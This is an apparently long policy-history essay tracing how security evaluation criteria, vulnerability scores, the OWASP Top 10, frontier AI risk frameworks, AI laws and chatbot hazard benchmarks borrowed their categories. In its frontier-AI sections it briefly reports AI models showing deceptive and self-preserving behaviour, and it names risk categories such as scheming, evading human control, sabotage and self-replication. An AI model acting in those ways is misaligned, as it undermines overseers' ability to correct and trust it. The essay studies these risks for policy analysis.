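ITSEC describes compatibility with existing work, above all the American Orange Book, as a constant consideration. Five of its ten example sets of functions matched Orange Book requirements and had names such as F-C2 and F-B1. A product with functions F-C2 and evidence at level E2 was meant to be equivalent to the Orange Book's class C2. The other five examples covered matters such as integrity, availability and networks.

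Computer manufacturers complained in ECMA's *Secure Information Processing versus the Concept of Product Evaluation* (1993) that the European criteria "deviated substantially" from the American ones. Companies selling on both sides of the Atlantic had to pay for two evaluations, and this cost pushed governments towards a single scheme more directly than any fault in the classes themselves. The classes also had critics in the United States, and by 1991 the National Academies regarded the Orange Book as "only an interim stage".

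### From a ladder to a menu

The United States first tried to write a successor on its own. In January 1993 the standards agency NIST and the National Security Agency (NSA) published draft Federal Criteria, and about 120 organisations sent more than 20,000 comments. According to NIST and NSA's *Federal Criteria for Information Technology Security Workshop Proceedings* (1993), about 128 people then met for two days to discuss them.

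The most common complaint was that the draft left out networks, distributed systems, encryption and personal computers. The workshop did not discuss these subjects in detail, because the draft had no text on them and another group was already studying them. The scope of the first draft therefore limited a very open process, at least for a time.

Participants also objected that the draft had failed to reproduce the old classes, and asked for those parts to be rewritten. They liked its "protection profiles", reusable lists of requirements for one type of product, but worried that too many would appear. At the workshop the two agencies announced that they would work with Canada and the European countries on a joint scheme, the Common Criteria. Its six-person editorial board included Mario Tinto of the NSA, who had helped write the Orange Book.

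The joint scheme covered the missing subjects. The Common Criteria Project published version 1.0 in 1996 and version 2.0 in 1998, with 11 classes of security functions, including communications and encryption. Anyone could now assemble a protection profile from these classes and separately choose one of seven Evaluation Assurance Levels, EAL1 to EAL7. ISO adopted the scheme as ISO/IEC 15408 in 1999.

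The new levels measure only how thoroughly someone has checked a product, so they match the old classes only roughly. A product at EAL3 has had about the same scrutiny as a C2 product, but it might be a firewall with none of C2's functions. To recreate C2, a buyer also needs a protection profile, and the project had profiles that replicated C2 and B1. EAL1 sits below C1 and has no Orange Book equivalent. It is the kind of weak entry level that Edwards's labels were meant to keep out.

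The Common Criteria replaced the Orange Book and no longer gave secrecy priority over other security goals, but it kept parts of the old scheme. Buyers could still ask for C2 under another name, and the seven assurance levels still ran from light testing to mathematical proof.

The new scheme also changed. Lipner reported that products evaluated under either scheme fared no better against attackers than other products, and by 2005 some national authorities were questioning the process. They eventually concluded that examining design documents in detail brought no benefit, and moved towards narrow lists of features with set tests. In 2014 the American authority decided that evaluating whole operating systems, the Orange Book's original purpose, was no longer worth the cost. The seven levels are still in the 2022 edition of the standard, but they matter less than they did.

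### What certification missed

Later schemes did not follow some of the Ware report's advice. Murdoch, Bond and Anderson (2012) used the report in *How Certification Systems Fail* to explain failures in the equipment that banks and shops use for card payments.

The Ware report recommended that experts working for the authority responsible for a system should test it. The NSA did this under the Orange Book. Under the Common Criteria, the vendor chooses a commercial laboratory and pays it, which rewards laboratories that ask fewer questions. A government body reviews the laboratory's report and can withdraw the laboratory's licence. Murdoch and colleagues knew of no laboratory that had lost its licence this way, and laboratories with high standards complained of losing business.

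The Ingenico i3300 was a shop terminal for entering card PINs. A thief could make a small hole in the case and use a paperclip to connect to a wire carrying unencrypted PINs and card details. A compartment at the back was large enough to hide the recording device. The vendor advertised the terminal as having passed a Common Criteria evaluation. A licensed laboratory had evaluated it, but no government certification body had taken part. The requirement was sound, since the relevant protection profile covered this kind of attack, but the payments industry ran the scheme badly.

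The IBM 4758, a device that stores banks' encryption keys, failed for a different reason. It had the highest rating under FIPS 140, an American standard for encryption equipment that drew on the Orange Book. That rating covered the hardware and its core software but not the program that decided which operations bank staff could perform.

The evaluation had not covered the device's program, which was the part banks most needed checked. The program was supposed to stop anyone from exporting a strong 112-bit key protected by a weak 56-bit key, which a computer can find by trying every possibility. Attackers could ask the device for two weak keys and work out both, which took two days in 2001. They could then join them as the halves of a single 112-bit key. The device accepted this as a strong key and exported its other keys encrypted with it, so the attackers could read them all.

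The Ware report had also recommended certifying the design, certifying each installation, and recertifying periodically. The Orange Book, FIPS 140 and the Common Criteria certify designs. The Department of Defense had warned that a rating did not approve a product for use in a particular place, and it kept a separate procedure for that approval. Commercial buyers who adopted the ratings did not necessarily have one. One panellist said in the National Academies' *Summary of a Workshop on Software Certification and Dependability* (2004) that people thought a C2 rating "meant something, but it didn't".

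These examples show that a category can outlast the safeguards that gave it meaning. Because they include only failures, they can't show how often certified products fail.

### Whether the Orange Book was locked in

The Orange Book meets the first condition of the lock-in test, that an alternative was known, because its drafters debated the menu in 1982. It also partly meets the last condition, that cost or disagreement prevented a switch, because managers froze the text to avoid reopening an agreement among the military services.

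There is no independent evidence that the Common Criteria's menu of requirements was better than the ladder of ratings it replaced. Years later, Schaefer still thought the ladder had been the right choice and called the Common Criteria "swollen and confusing". He was an author of the ladder and so not a neutral judge, but Lipner's account of how evaluated products fared shows no clear advantage for the menu either. Nobody seems to have measured the overall gains and losses from switching. Governments did replace the ladder, which suggests that they found the change worthwhile, mainly because one international evaluation could take the place of several national ones.

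Path dependence is easier to support. ITSEC included example functions chosen to match the American classes, and the Common Criteria had profiles that copied C2 and B1. If Claybrook's menu had been adopted in 1982, later committees would have had no such classes to copy.

### Four versions of a vulnerability score

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) gives each software flaw a score from 0 to 10. The National Infrastructure Advisory Council, a panel that advises the US president, released the first version in February 2005. Engineers from companies such as Cisco, Symantec and Qualys had helped write it, and outsiders had little chance to review it before its release. The council soon handed it to FIRST, an international association of security response teams, which has published every version since.

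The CVSS base score combines how easy a flaw is to exploit with how much it harms confidentiality, integrity and availability, the same three goals that ITSEC used in 1991. The first version did not account for whether an attack needed a victim to do something, such as open a file, or whether the damage could spread to other systems. Users reported serious problems with it, and FIRST began revising it almost immediately.

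| Version | Added | Redefined | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (2007) | Attacks from a neighbouring network; finer grades of difficulty | Users, not the base score, now decide which of the three harms matters most | The "impact bias" setting that had done this |
| 3 (2015) | Action by a victim; effects beyond the flawed component; attacks needing physical access | "Authentication" became "privileges required"; harm went from partial or complete to low or high | Measures of collateral damage and of how many systems were exposed |
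| 3.1 (2019) | No new base measures | Clearer definitions, with a reminder that the score measures severity and not risk | No base measures |
| 4 (2023) | Conditions an attack depends on; separate ratings for harm to other systems; optional notes on matters such as physical safety | Scores come from groups of flaws that experts ranked | The single yes-or-no measure of wider effects; measures of available fixes and of confidence in the report |

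Every version of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability, but the ratings have changed in meaning. Heartbleed, a flaw discovered in 2014, let attackers read fragments of a web server's memory. Under version 2, the harm to confidentiality was only "partial" because an attacker could not read everything, and the flaw scored 5.0. Under version 3, the harm was "high" because the fragments could include the server's secret keys, and the score rose to 7.5.

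The method of calculation changed as well. Earlier versions assigned a number to each answer and combined the numbers with a formula. For version 4, FIRST sorted about 15 million possible combinations of answers into 270 groups and used experts' comparisons to rank them. Old and new scores are therefore not directly comparable, although both run from 0 to 10.

Most of these changes fixed problems found in practical use. For instance, a score that ignored damage to other systems worked poorly for flaws that let an attacker escape from a virtual computer into the machine hosting it. Version 3's yes-or-no answer on whether damage spread was hard to apply consistently, so version 4 replaced it with separate ratings for the other systems and kept the original three harms.

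CVSS has some of the features that make a standard hard to leave. Public databases and scanning tools use it, and under payment card industry rules an external security scan fails if it finds a flaw scoring 4.0 or more. But CVSS does not meet the test for lock-in, because nobody has shown that replacing its three harms (loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability) would give better severity ratings, or that the gain would justify rewriting tools and contracts. Alternatives such as the Exploit Prediction Scoring System exist, but that system estimates how likely attackers are to use a flaw in the next 30 days, not how severe the flaw is, and FIRST runs it alongside CVSS.

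CVSS still divides harm into losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability. ITSEC used the same three categories fourteen years before CVSS, which suggests they lasted because security engineers already shared them. Their survival is therefore weak evidence that CVSS's early contributors were influential.

### The category that OWASP withdrew

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free guidance on software security, released its first Top 10 in 2003 without cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious page makes a logged-in user's browser send a request the user never intended. OWASP added it in 2007 and removed it in 2017, after finding it in only about 5% of the applications in its data. Broken access control, which lets users do things they have no permission to do, was on the first list and ranked first in 2021.

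The dispute began in April 2017, when the project's leaders published a draft of a new edition. Its seventh entry, "Insufficient Attack Protection", covered applications that were unable to detect, block and respond to attacks. Critics objected that all the other entries described weaknesses in an application, while this one described the absence of an extra defence. They also objected that the entry would promote products that block attacks while an application runs. Contrast Security, which had suggested the category, sold such a product, and one of the list's long-standing leaders was a co-founder of the company.

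A place on the list could be worth money, because companies use the list to plan security tests and the payment card industry's rules have referred to it. The connection created a conflict of interest but does not prove bad faith. People who build a defence usually believe others need it, and they often know the subject best.

OWASP did not adopt the draft. New leaders took over the project, reopened the call for data and surveyed people in the industry. They published a second draft in October and the final list in November, without the disputed category. According to the 2017 edition, more than 40 security firms supplied data and over 500 people answered the survey. Eight entries came from the data and two from the survey.

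One of the two survey entries was "Insufficient Logging and Monitoring", which covers the failure to notice attacks. Part of the original idea survived, but without the requirement to block attacks automatically. Another new entry in the first draft, "Underprotected APIs", also disappeared, although it had attracted less suspicion. Public comment removed one vendor's favoured category and also changed who ran the project and how they chose the entries.

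The disputed category is not an example of lock-in, because OWASP never adopted it and nobody had built tests around it. The older entries are not examples either. OWASP has merged, renamed or dropped many of them, and those that remain, such as broken access control, still describe common flaws. Nobody has identified a better alternative that OWASP knew about but could not adopt.

Timing probably helped OWASP's critics. The category had existed for only a few months, so removing it did not affect most users, and the firms that stood to gain from it had no installed base. The agency that wanted a C3 class failed to get one. It was asking to change a scheme that other agencies were already being pressed to accept. Both requests came during a period of open comment, but only OWASP's draft could still be rewritten without much disruption to its sponsors.

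## Where the risk categories in frontier AI frameworks came from

The three harms in the vulnerability score probably lasted because security engineers already agreed on them. Since 2023, AI company frameworks and laws have also repeatedly covered the same four subjects: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; cyberattacks; autonomy, including AI that does AI research; and manipulation. Later writers may have copied the first lists, or separate groups may have reached the same view of the gravest dangers. Benchmarks for ordinary chatbots use longer lists of hazards, which have a separate history.

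### The first lists

Companies tested for some of these dangers before any of them published a framework. Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI asked outside experts to test whether the model could help with weapons, hacking and influence operations. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources without human help.

Two months later Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) published a general list in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. Their nine dangerous capabilities fit the four subjects as follows:

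- **Weapons:** helping someone to acquire them.
- **Cyberattack:** cyber-offence.
- **Autonomy and AI research:** AI development, long-horizon planning, deception, situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and whether someone is testing it) and self-proliferation (spreading copies of itself).
- **Manipulation:** persuasion and manipulation, and political strategy.

Toby Shevlane worked at Google DeepMind, and his co-authors included Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Jade Leung and Daniel Kokotajlo of OpenAI. The three companies that later published the first frameworks therefore all had staff on the paper. Anthropic published its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind released its *Frontier Safety Framework* in May 2024.

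DeepMind staff had led the paper, but DeepMind's framework covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research and left out manipulation. Writing an early list of risks evidently did not guarantee influence, even within the lead author's own company.

### Anthropic's debt to laboratory biosafety

Anthropic modelled its "AI Safety Levels" loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories. Those run from level 1, for microbes that seldom make healthy people ill, to level 4, for agents such as the Ebola virus, which researchers handle in sealed laboratories. Each level up requires stricter precautions.

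Anthropic's level 1 was for systems that posed no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as chess programs. Level 2 covered the models of 2023, which showed early signs of dangerous abilities but gave little help beyond what a search engine could. A model reached level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed low-level autonomy. Anthropic left the definition of level 4 for later.

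Anthropic borrowed its system of levels from biosafety and chose which dangers to apply it to. Microbiologists use two scales, risk groups for organisms and biosafety levels for laboratories, so the danger and the precautions have separate labels. Anthropic at first used one number for both. The second version of its framework, from October 2024, used the levels only for safeguards and gave capabilities their own thresholds, which brought it closer to the biosafety system.

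The analogy is weaker on evidence, because microbiologists can use records of infections to classify an organism, while nobody had a record of AI catastrophes from which to set a threshold. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, collected complaints that the companies' thresholds were vague. For example, OpenAI's 2023 framework used the phrase "meaningfully improved assistance", and observers could reasonably disagree about when a model gives that much help with a CBRN weapon. Anthropic was also still working out which capabilities would require its level 4 safeguards.

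Anthropic's safety levels, its most distinctive idea, came before the other companies' formats but did not become the common one. OpenAI instead graded each danger from low to critical, and DeepMind set "critical capability levels" within each subject. The European code of practice and California's law do not use Anthropic's levels either.

### How the companies revised their own lists

Anthropic's first policy treated a model's ability to replicate itself as a main sign of dangerous autonomy. The second version replaced that threshold with one for AI research and kept general autonomy only as a checkpoint that would prompt further testing. It called for investigating cyber operations but set no threshold for them. The third version, in February 2026, narrowed the weapons category to chemical and biological weapons and added sabotage by the model.

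In February 2025 DeepMind widened its biosecurity category to cover all chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, whereas OpenAI took nuclear and radiological weapons off its tracked list two months later. The same DeepMind update replaced the autonomy category with one for "deceptive alignment", in which a model deliberately undermines human control. In September 2025 DeepMind added a category for harmful manipulation.

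DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI now all treat AI research as a risk category, but each measures it differently. DeepMind's 2024 framework gave tripling the pace of algorithmic progress as an example of a dangerous acceleration. The second version of Anthropic's framework covered models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company or dramatically speed up progress. The top level in OpenAI's 2025 framework required a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A model that quadrupled the pace would exceed DeepMind's example figure but fall short of OpenAI's.

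These definitions can have consequences outside the companies that write them. *AI #193* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported that when Anthropic was preparing to sell shares in late 2026, it warned investors that it "may imminently meet" its own policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress.

Pistillo wanted standards bodies such as ISO to replace the companies' separate thresholds with one taxonomy of "precursory capabilities", the smaller skills a model needs before it can do something dangerous. Under his proposal, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, would first build a preliminary consensus. This would let the companies with the earliest frameworks shape the first draft. His worked example was scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims. He worked at Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, so he had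 a possible conflict of interest, as did the security vendor that suggested the OWASP category.

### The lists that governments wrote

Governments were drawing up lists of AI risks at the same time. In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to test their models for biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyber capabilities, the ability to control physical systems or self-replicate, and societal risks such as discrimination. In October 2023 the G7 countries issued a code of conduct for AI developers with a longer list, which added nuclear risks and models that train other models.

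The introductory text of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains much of the G7 list and attributes the concerns to "international approaches". The Act, the G7 list, and the earlier text that the White House and the companies agreed together all use the phrase "vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use" to describe the cyber danger. The list was clearly copied from one document to the next, starting with that earlier text, so neither the White House nor the companies can claim sole authorship of it.

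President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used a shorter list: help with CBRN weapons, powerful cyberattacks, and evasion of human control through deception. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, but the same three dangers are the core of California's SB 53. The order came out more than a month before OpenAI's framework, so OpenAI's list cannot be the sole source of California's.

SB 53's risk categories came more directly from SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. Scott Wiener wrote both bills. SB 1047 covered CBRN weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and serious crimes by models acting with limited human oversight. SB 53 kept those subjects and listed models evading control as a separate danger. It does not cover manipulation as such, though theft by deception could count.

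International agreement at first focused more on having companies publish frameworks than on which risks the frameworks should cover. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks with thresholds for severe risks, but the commitments let each company choose the risks.

Government testers chose a narrower set of risk categories. Late in 2024 the US and UK AI safety institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. They examined biological capabilities, cyber capabilities, and software and AI development, but not manipulation. In June 2025 the US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the Commerce Secretary named cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as its priorities.

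A year later Trump signed an order for voluntary evaluation of frontier models and early government access to them, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. In October 2026 the White House's new Super Intelligence Force commissioned a report on risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and model control, according to Hashim and Irwin's *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (2026). Two US administrations with very different AI policies have prioritised biology and cyberattacks, which supports the idea that governments choose those two categories for their own reasons.

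### Persuasion and manipulation

The first draft of the European code, from November 2024, specified six risks: the four in the final version, plus automated AI research and large-scale discrimination. The final code moved automated AI research from the specified risks to an appendix of capabilities that providers must consider when they look for further risks. That appendix has counterparts for nearly all of Shevlane and colleagues' nine capabilities, including long-horizon planning and self-replication.

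The final code kept manipulation as a risk category. The first draft called it "persuasion and manipulation", and by March 2025 the drafters had renamed it "harmful manipulation". OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked categories in April, three months before the final code. If the drafters had simply been following OpenAI's current practice, they would probably have dropped it too.

OpenAI and the European drafters applied different tests. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI tracked a danger only if it was plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with existing technology, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. Persuasion does gradual damage that society can sometimes correct. The European drafters worked from the AI Act's idea of systemic risk, which includes effects on society as a whole. They defined harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs,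 aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions.

The European definition is narrower than OpenAI's original category, which covered any content that might change people's beliefs. A chatbot that persuades one customer to buy a car could have scored on OpenAI's scale but would not meet the European definition.

OpenAI later borrowed the European term. DeepMind may have done the same. It added "harmful manipulation" two months after the final code, and its version also concerned high-stakes settings. But DeepMind had been studying manipulation since at least the 2023 paper, so the code may have influenced the category's name, its timing or neither.

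### Self-improvement enters a federal bill

The clearest copying is between laws. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte introduced in July, uses California's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It also uses California's list of crimes by unsupervised models: murder, assault, extortion and theft, "including such theft by false pretense". Two drafting teams are very unlikely to have added that last detail independently. The bill also repeats California's exception for harm that a model caused only in combination with other software.

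Congresswoman Lori Trahan worked on the bill with Obernolte. Her office's *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act (discussion draft)* (2026) described the aim of an earlier draft as raising leading state laws on transparency and auditing to national standards.

The House drafters revised the risk categories they borrowed. They put cyber weapons beside CBRN weapons and replaced California's "expert-level" assistance with assistance "that is not publicly available". California's law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if someone is hurt or killed, but the July bill dropped that condition.

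The July definition did not mention AI that improves itself, although Shevlane and colleagues had included AI development in their 2023 list. Trahan's November revision added self-improvement. In *Policy can still work on short timelines*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) described a new category of catastrophic risk from "recursive self-improvement", the point at which AI can train a more powerful successor by itself. They reported that fears had risen sharply after evidence that AI was speeding up development at Anthropic. A California report that week called for state power to cap self-improvement.

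In 1965, long before any of these lists, the mathematician I. J. Good described machines designing better machines. The idea seems to have entered the bill because the danger had begun to look close. By then it had been on a published list for three and a half years, which had not been enough to get it into the bill.

In August 2026, Representative Suhas Subramanyam sought new language on containing AI models after an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

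Naming self-improvement as a risk does not limit it. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) described the revised FRONTIER Act as the least prescriptive of three federal bills, with no binding safety standards. They called a rival draft, the SAFE AI Act, the first bill to address self-improvement directly. That bill would let CAISI hold companies to limits on how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Congress had passed none of the three bills by early December.

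Measurement is another obstacle. In its proposal for a federal framework, OpenAI also wanted CAISI to assess self-improvement. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objected that metrics for self-improvement and loss of control do not yet exist. OpenAI's leaders have separately proposed perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a general metric.

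Whoever fills this gap could have considerable influence. Under the July bill, independent organisations seeking a licence to check AI companies must propose their own benchmarks and metrics, and officials can revoke the licence if new technology makes those methods obsolete. Officials can also raise the bill's thresholds for computing power and company size by regulation, but they cannot use this power to change the list of dangers. The first measures are therefore easier to replace than the first categories.

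### The categories side by side

In the table, "listed" marks a category in an issuer's first version. "Kept", "added", "redefined" and "dropped" are relative to the issuer's previous version or, for the European code, to its first draft. A dash means the document has no such category.

| Date | Document | CBRN weapons | Cyberattack | Autonomy and AI research | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
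| May 2023 | Shevlane and colleagues | Listed as weapons acquisition | Listed | Listed as five capabilities | Listed as two capabilities |
| Sept 2023 | Anthropic, version 1 | Listed, mainly biological | Named as an example | Listed: self-replication | – |
| Dec 2023 | OpenAI, beta | Listed | Listed | Listed: model autonomy | Listed: persuasion |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind, version 1 | Listed: biological only | Listed | Listed: autonomy; AI research | – |
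| May 2024 | Seoul commitments | Left to companies | Left to companies | Left to companies | Left to companies |
| Oct 2024 | Anthropic, version 2 | Kept | Redefined: under investigation | Redefined: AI research replaces self-replication | – |
| Nov–Dec 2024 | US and UK joint tests | Tested: biological only | Tested | Tested: software and AI development | – |
| Feb 2025 | Google DeepMind, version 2 | Redefined: widened to CBRN | Kept | AI research kept; autonomy dropped; deceptive alignment added | – |
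| Apr 2025 | OpenAI, version 2 | Redefined: biological and chemical | Kept | Redefined: self-improvement | Dropped |
| July 2025 | European code | Kept | Kept | Loss of control kept; AI research dropped to appendix | Redefined: harmful manipulation |
| Sept 2025 | Google DeepMind, version 3 | Kept | Kept | Kept | Added |
| Sept 2025 | California SB 53 | Listed | Listed, if the model acts unsupervised | Listed: evading control | – |
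| Feb 2026 | Anthropic, version 3 | Redefined: chemical and biological | No threshold | AI research kept; sabotage added | – |
| May 2026 | OpenAI, governance framework | Redefined: European heading | Redefined: European definition | Redefined: loss of control | Added back, without risk levels |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Listed | Listed, including cyber weapons | Listed: evading control | – |
| Nov 2026 | Revised FRONTIER Act | No change reported | No change reported | Self-improvement added | No change reported |

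Cyberattacks and biological weapons are the most stable subjects. Both appear in some form in every document that names its categories, although Anthropic has never set a cyber threshold. Manipulation is the least stable. Autonomy has been in every list, but under different names, so counting headings would overstate how much the concern has changed.

### Copying or independent agreement

If separate groups had independently identified the most serious dangers, their lists should match on the main subjects but differ in arbitrary details such as numbers and wording, whereas copied lists should match on the details too. Shared wording is useful evidence of copying only when it is unusual. OpenAI's 2023 risk grades of low, medium, high and critical are also severity ratings in the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, but anyone might choose those four words.

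The companies' definitions of catastrophe suggest a common source. Shevlane and colleagues illustrated extreme risk with tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic's first policy used thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, and OpenAI's 2023 and 2025 frameworks also used hundreds of billions. California's legislators instead chose $1 billion, at least a hundred times less, and OpenAI moved close to that figure in its 2026 framework.

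The same people also appear at several stages. Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung, two of Shevlane's co-authors, were among the independent experts who led the drafting of the European code. Leung became chief technology officer of the UK institute, and Paul Christiano, another co-author, became head of AI safety at the US one. Allan Dafoe, the paper's last author, helped introduce DeepMind's framework. A list of dangers could have spread through these careers, but they don't prove that it did, because governments also hire people for expertise that would lead them to identify the same dangers.

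Citations provide only limited evidence of where the risk categories came from. OpenAI credits earlier Responsible Scaling Policies, but this doesn't show how much it took from them. Statutes rarely cite sources, so statements such as the one from Trahan's office are unusually valuable.

There is a good case that developers agreed independently on weapons and cyberattacks as risk categories. Defence planners used the term CBRN long before large language models existed, and governments already had agencies working on both dangers. A California State Assembly committee justified attention to frontier models by citing researchers' findings that AI could help create biological and chemical weapons, and that some models had shown deceptive and self-preserving behaviour.

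AI companies produce much of the evidence that legislators rely on. *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (Abdu and Jacobs, 2026) argues that companies present their evaluations in the language of formal standards, which gives the results an authority that normally comes from expert consensus. Even when legislators draw their own conclusions from this evidence, they may still be relying on the companies' choice of what to test.

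Each of the two readings therefore fits a different part of the record. American legislators copied from one another, and the AI Act drew on the G7. No single company's scheme prevailed, but the companies' first lists came from a small group of people who had already written such a list together, so the agreement among the three companies counts as roughly one opinion.

Records of the European drafting would be a stronger test, especially if they showed who proposed removing AI research and discrimination from the six original risks. Lists from people outside the circle would help too. Pistillo noted that 17 Chinese developers had made their own safety commitments by the start of 2025, including a promise to define "realistic safety risk baselines". If those developers chose the same four subjects for their frameworks, that would be weak evidence of independent agreement, because they could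 already have read the American frameworks.

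## Where the hazard categories in chatbot safety benchmarks came from

Frontier frameworks deal with catastrophes. Companies also test chatbots against lists of more ordinary harms, such as helping with fraud or encouraging self-harm. Only weapons of mass destruction have a heading in both. Most frontier frameworks also have a heading for hacking, but the main chatbot list includes it only as one example of a non-violent crime.

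### From a survey of risks to a set of tests

In December 2021 Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind published *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, which sorted 21 risks into six areas: discrimination and toxicity; leaks of private or dangerous information; misinformation; malicious use; harms from how people interact with chatbots, such as trusting them too much; and environmental and economic harms. A shorter version in 2022 kept the 21 risks and separated those that researchers had already observed from those they only expected. Testers cannot assess some of these risks, such as environmental damage, by questioning a chatbot.

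MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academics known for its speed tests of AI systems, set up a safety working group at the end of 2023. The following April Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons*, presented 13 hazard categories. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a method for scoring the answers, and this one had questions for seven of the 13:

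- **Tested:** violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, indiscriminate weapons, suicide and self-harm, and hate.
- **Not yet tested:** specialised advice, privacy, intellectual property, elections, defamation and sexual content.

A few of the paper's authors drew up the list over ten weeks, using comments from the group's weekly meetings. They reviewed more than 25 existing taxonomies and the content rules of online platforms, and they interviewed 12 experts from civil society. A hazard qualified if most countries treat it as a crime, or if it poses an especially high risk to society or to individuals.

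The result is closer to a criminal code combined with a platform's content rules than to Weidinger's taxonomy. It has no category for general misinformation, bias that falls short of hate, or excessive trust in chatbots. Weidinger's team was early and its work is widely cited, but it did not set the test's categories. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) is typical. It cites the 2021 paper to support using a shared taxonomy, then takes its categories from MLCommons.

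### Meta gives up its own list

Meta published a list of hazard categories before MLCommons did. In December 2023, *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues) introduced a language model of the same name that classifies a user's message or a chatbot's reply in a conversation as safe or unsafe. The model used six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, guns and illegal weapons, controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning. Inan and colleagues called this a sample taxonomy and said they had written it because no standard existed.

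Four months later Meta replaced it. Llama Guard 2 used 11 of the 13 MLCommons categories, leaving out elections and defamation. Meta explained that judging those two requires up-to-date facts, which the filter could not look up. The next generation added both, along with a category for misuse of a chatbot's ability to run code, for a total of 14 in *Llama Guard 3 8B*. The version for images, *Llama Guard 3 11B Vision*, has the 13 MLCommons categories. NVIDIA, which hosts Llama Guard 4, describes that model's categories as the MLCommons ones plus code misuse.

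Meta contributed to the list it adopted. Two of its researchers, Brian Fuller and Davide Testuggine, co-wrote both the first Llama Guard paper and the MLCommons paper. Llama Guard 2 listed eight examples of violent crimes against people, from terrorism to kidnapping. The MLCommons paper of the same month had a different set, but version 1.0 of the benchmark has the same eight as Llama Guard 2, in the same order. Meta may have taken them from an MLCommons working draft, or MLCommons may have taken them from Meta.

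### Twelve categories in version 1.0

MLCommons renamed the benchmark AILuminate for version 1.0. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes 12 hazard categories, all of them tested. The benchmark has 12,000 prompts in a secret official set and another 12,000 for practice. Twelve of the 13 earlier categories remained separate, and elections became part of specialised advice.

This merger also changed what counts as a failure. In version 0.5, the elections category covered false information about how, when or where to vote. In version 1.0, graders check only whether advice on voting, health, money or law comes with a disclaimer, not whether it is true. A chatbot can therefore pass after giving the wrong polling date if it suggests checking with an expert, and fail after giving the right date without a disclaimer. Ghosh and colleagues list inaccurate medical advice among the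 hazards the benchmark does not test.

They also left out bias, although a separate team was working on a test for gender stereotypes. The working group was open to anyone, but it held no public comment period, which Ghosh and colleagues counted as a limitation.

| Date | List | Categories | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2021 | Weidinger's taxonomy | 21 risks in six areas | – |
| Dec 2023 | Llama Guard | 6 | – |
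| Apr 2024 | MLCommons 0.5 | 13, with tests for 7 | New list |
| Apr 2024 | Llama Guard 2 | 11 | Replacement: MLCommons list without elections and defamation |
| 2024 | Llama Guard 3 8B | 14 | Extension: elections, defamation, code misuse |
| 2025 | AILuminate 1.0 | 12, all tested | Redefinition: elections merged into specialised advice |

### How the list spreads

Hazard categories pass from one product to the next through training data. For the first Llama Guard, Meta's staff sorted nearly 14,000 prompts and responses into the model's six categories. For Llama Guard 2, Meta started from the same examples and relabelled them with the MLCommons categories, which any filter trained on those labels will also learn.

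The training method also teaches the filter to pass any harm that its current list of categories omits. For some training examples, Inan and colleagues deleted the violated category from the filter's instructions and changed the example's label to "safe". They did this so that users could choose which categories to enforce. Users can also write a new list into the instructions without retraining the filter.

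Other developers then build on the filter. Mozilla.ai's software documentation page *Llama Guard* attributes all 14 categories to MLCommons, including the one Meta added. The small filter in the 2026 distillation recipe merges AILuminate's 12 hazards into seven groups because some hazards had too few training examples to stand alone. It converts the groups back into the original 12 for benchmarking, which loses detail.

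Test scores give developers a reason to adopt the MLCommons list. Filters are often measured by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of unsafe items a filter catches with the share of flagged items that are unsafe. On Meta's new test, the original Llama Guard scored 0.665 and Llama Guard 2 scored 0.915. Meta attributed the older filter's low score to the move from six categories to 11. A company with its own list would be at the same disadvantage on any test that uses the MLCommons list.

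Switching to different hazard categories does not seem to take much work if someone has already labelled examples for them. Llama Guard 2 scored 0.736 on BeaverTails, a research dataset with different categories, and 0.852 after Meta trained it on examples from that dataset.

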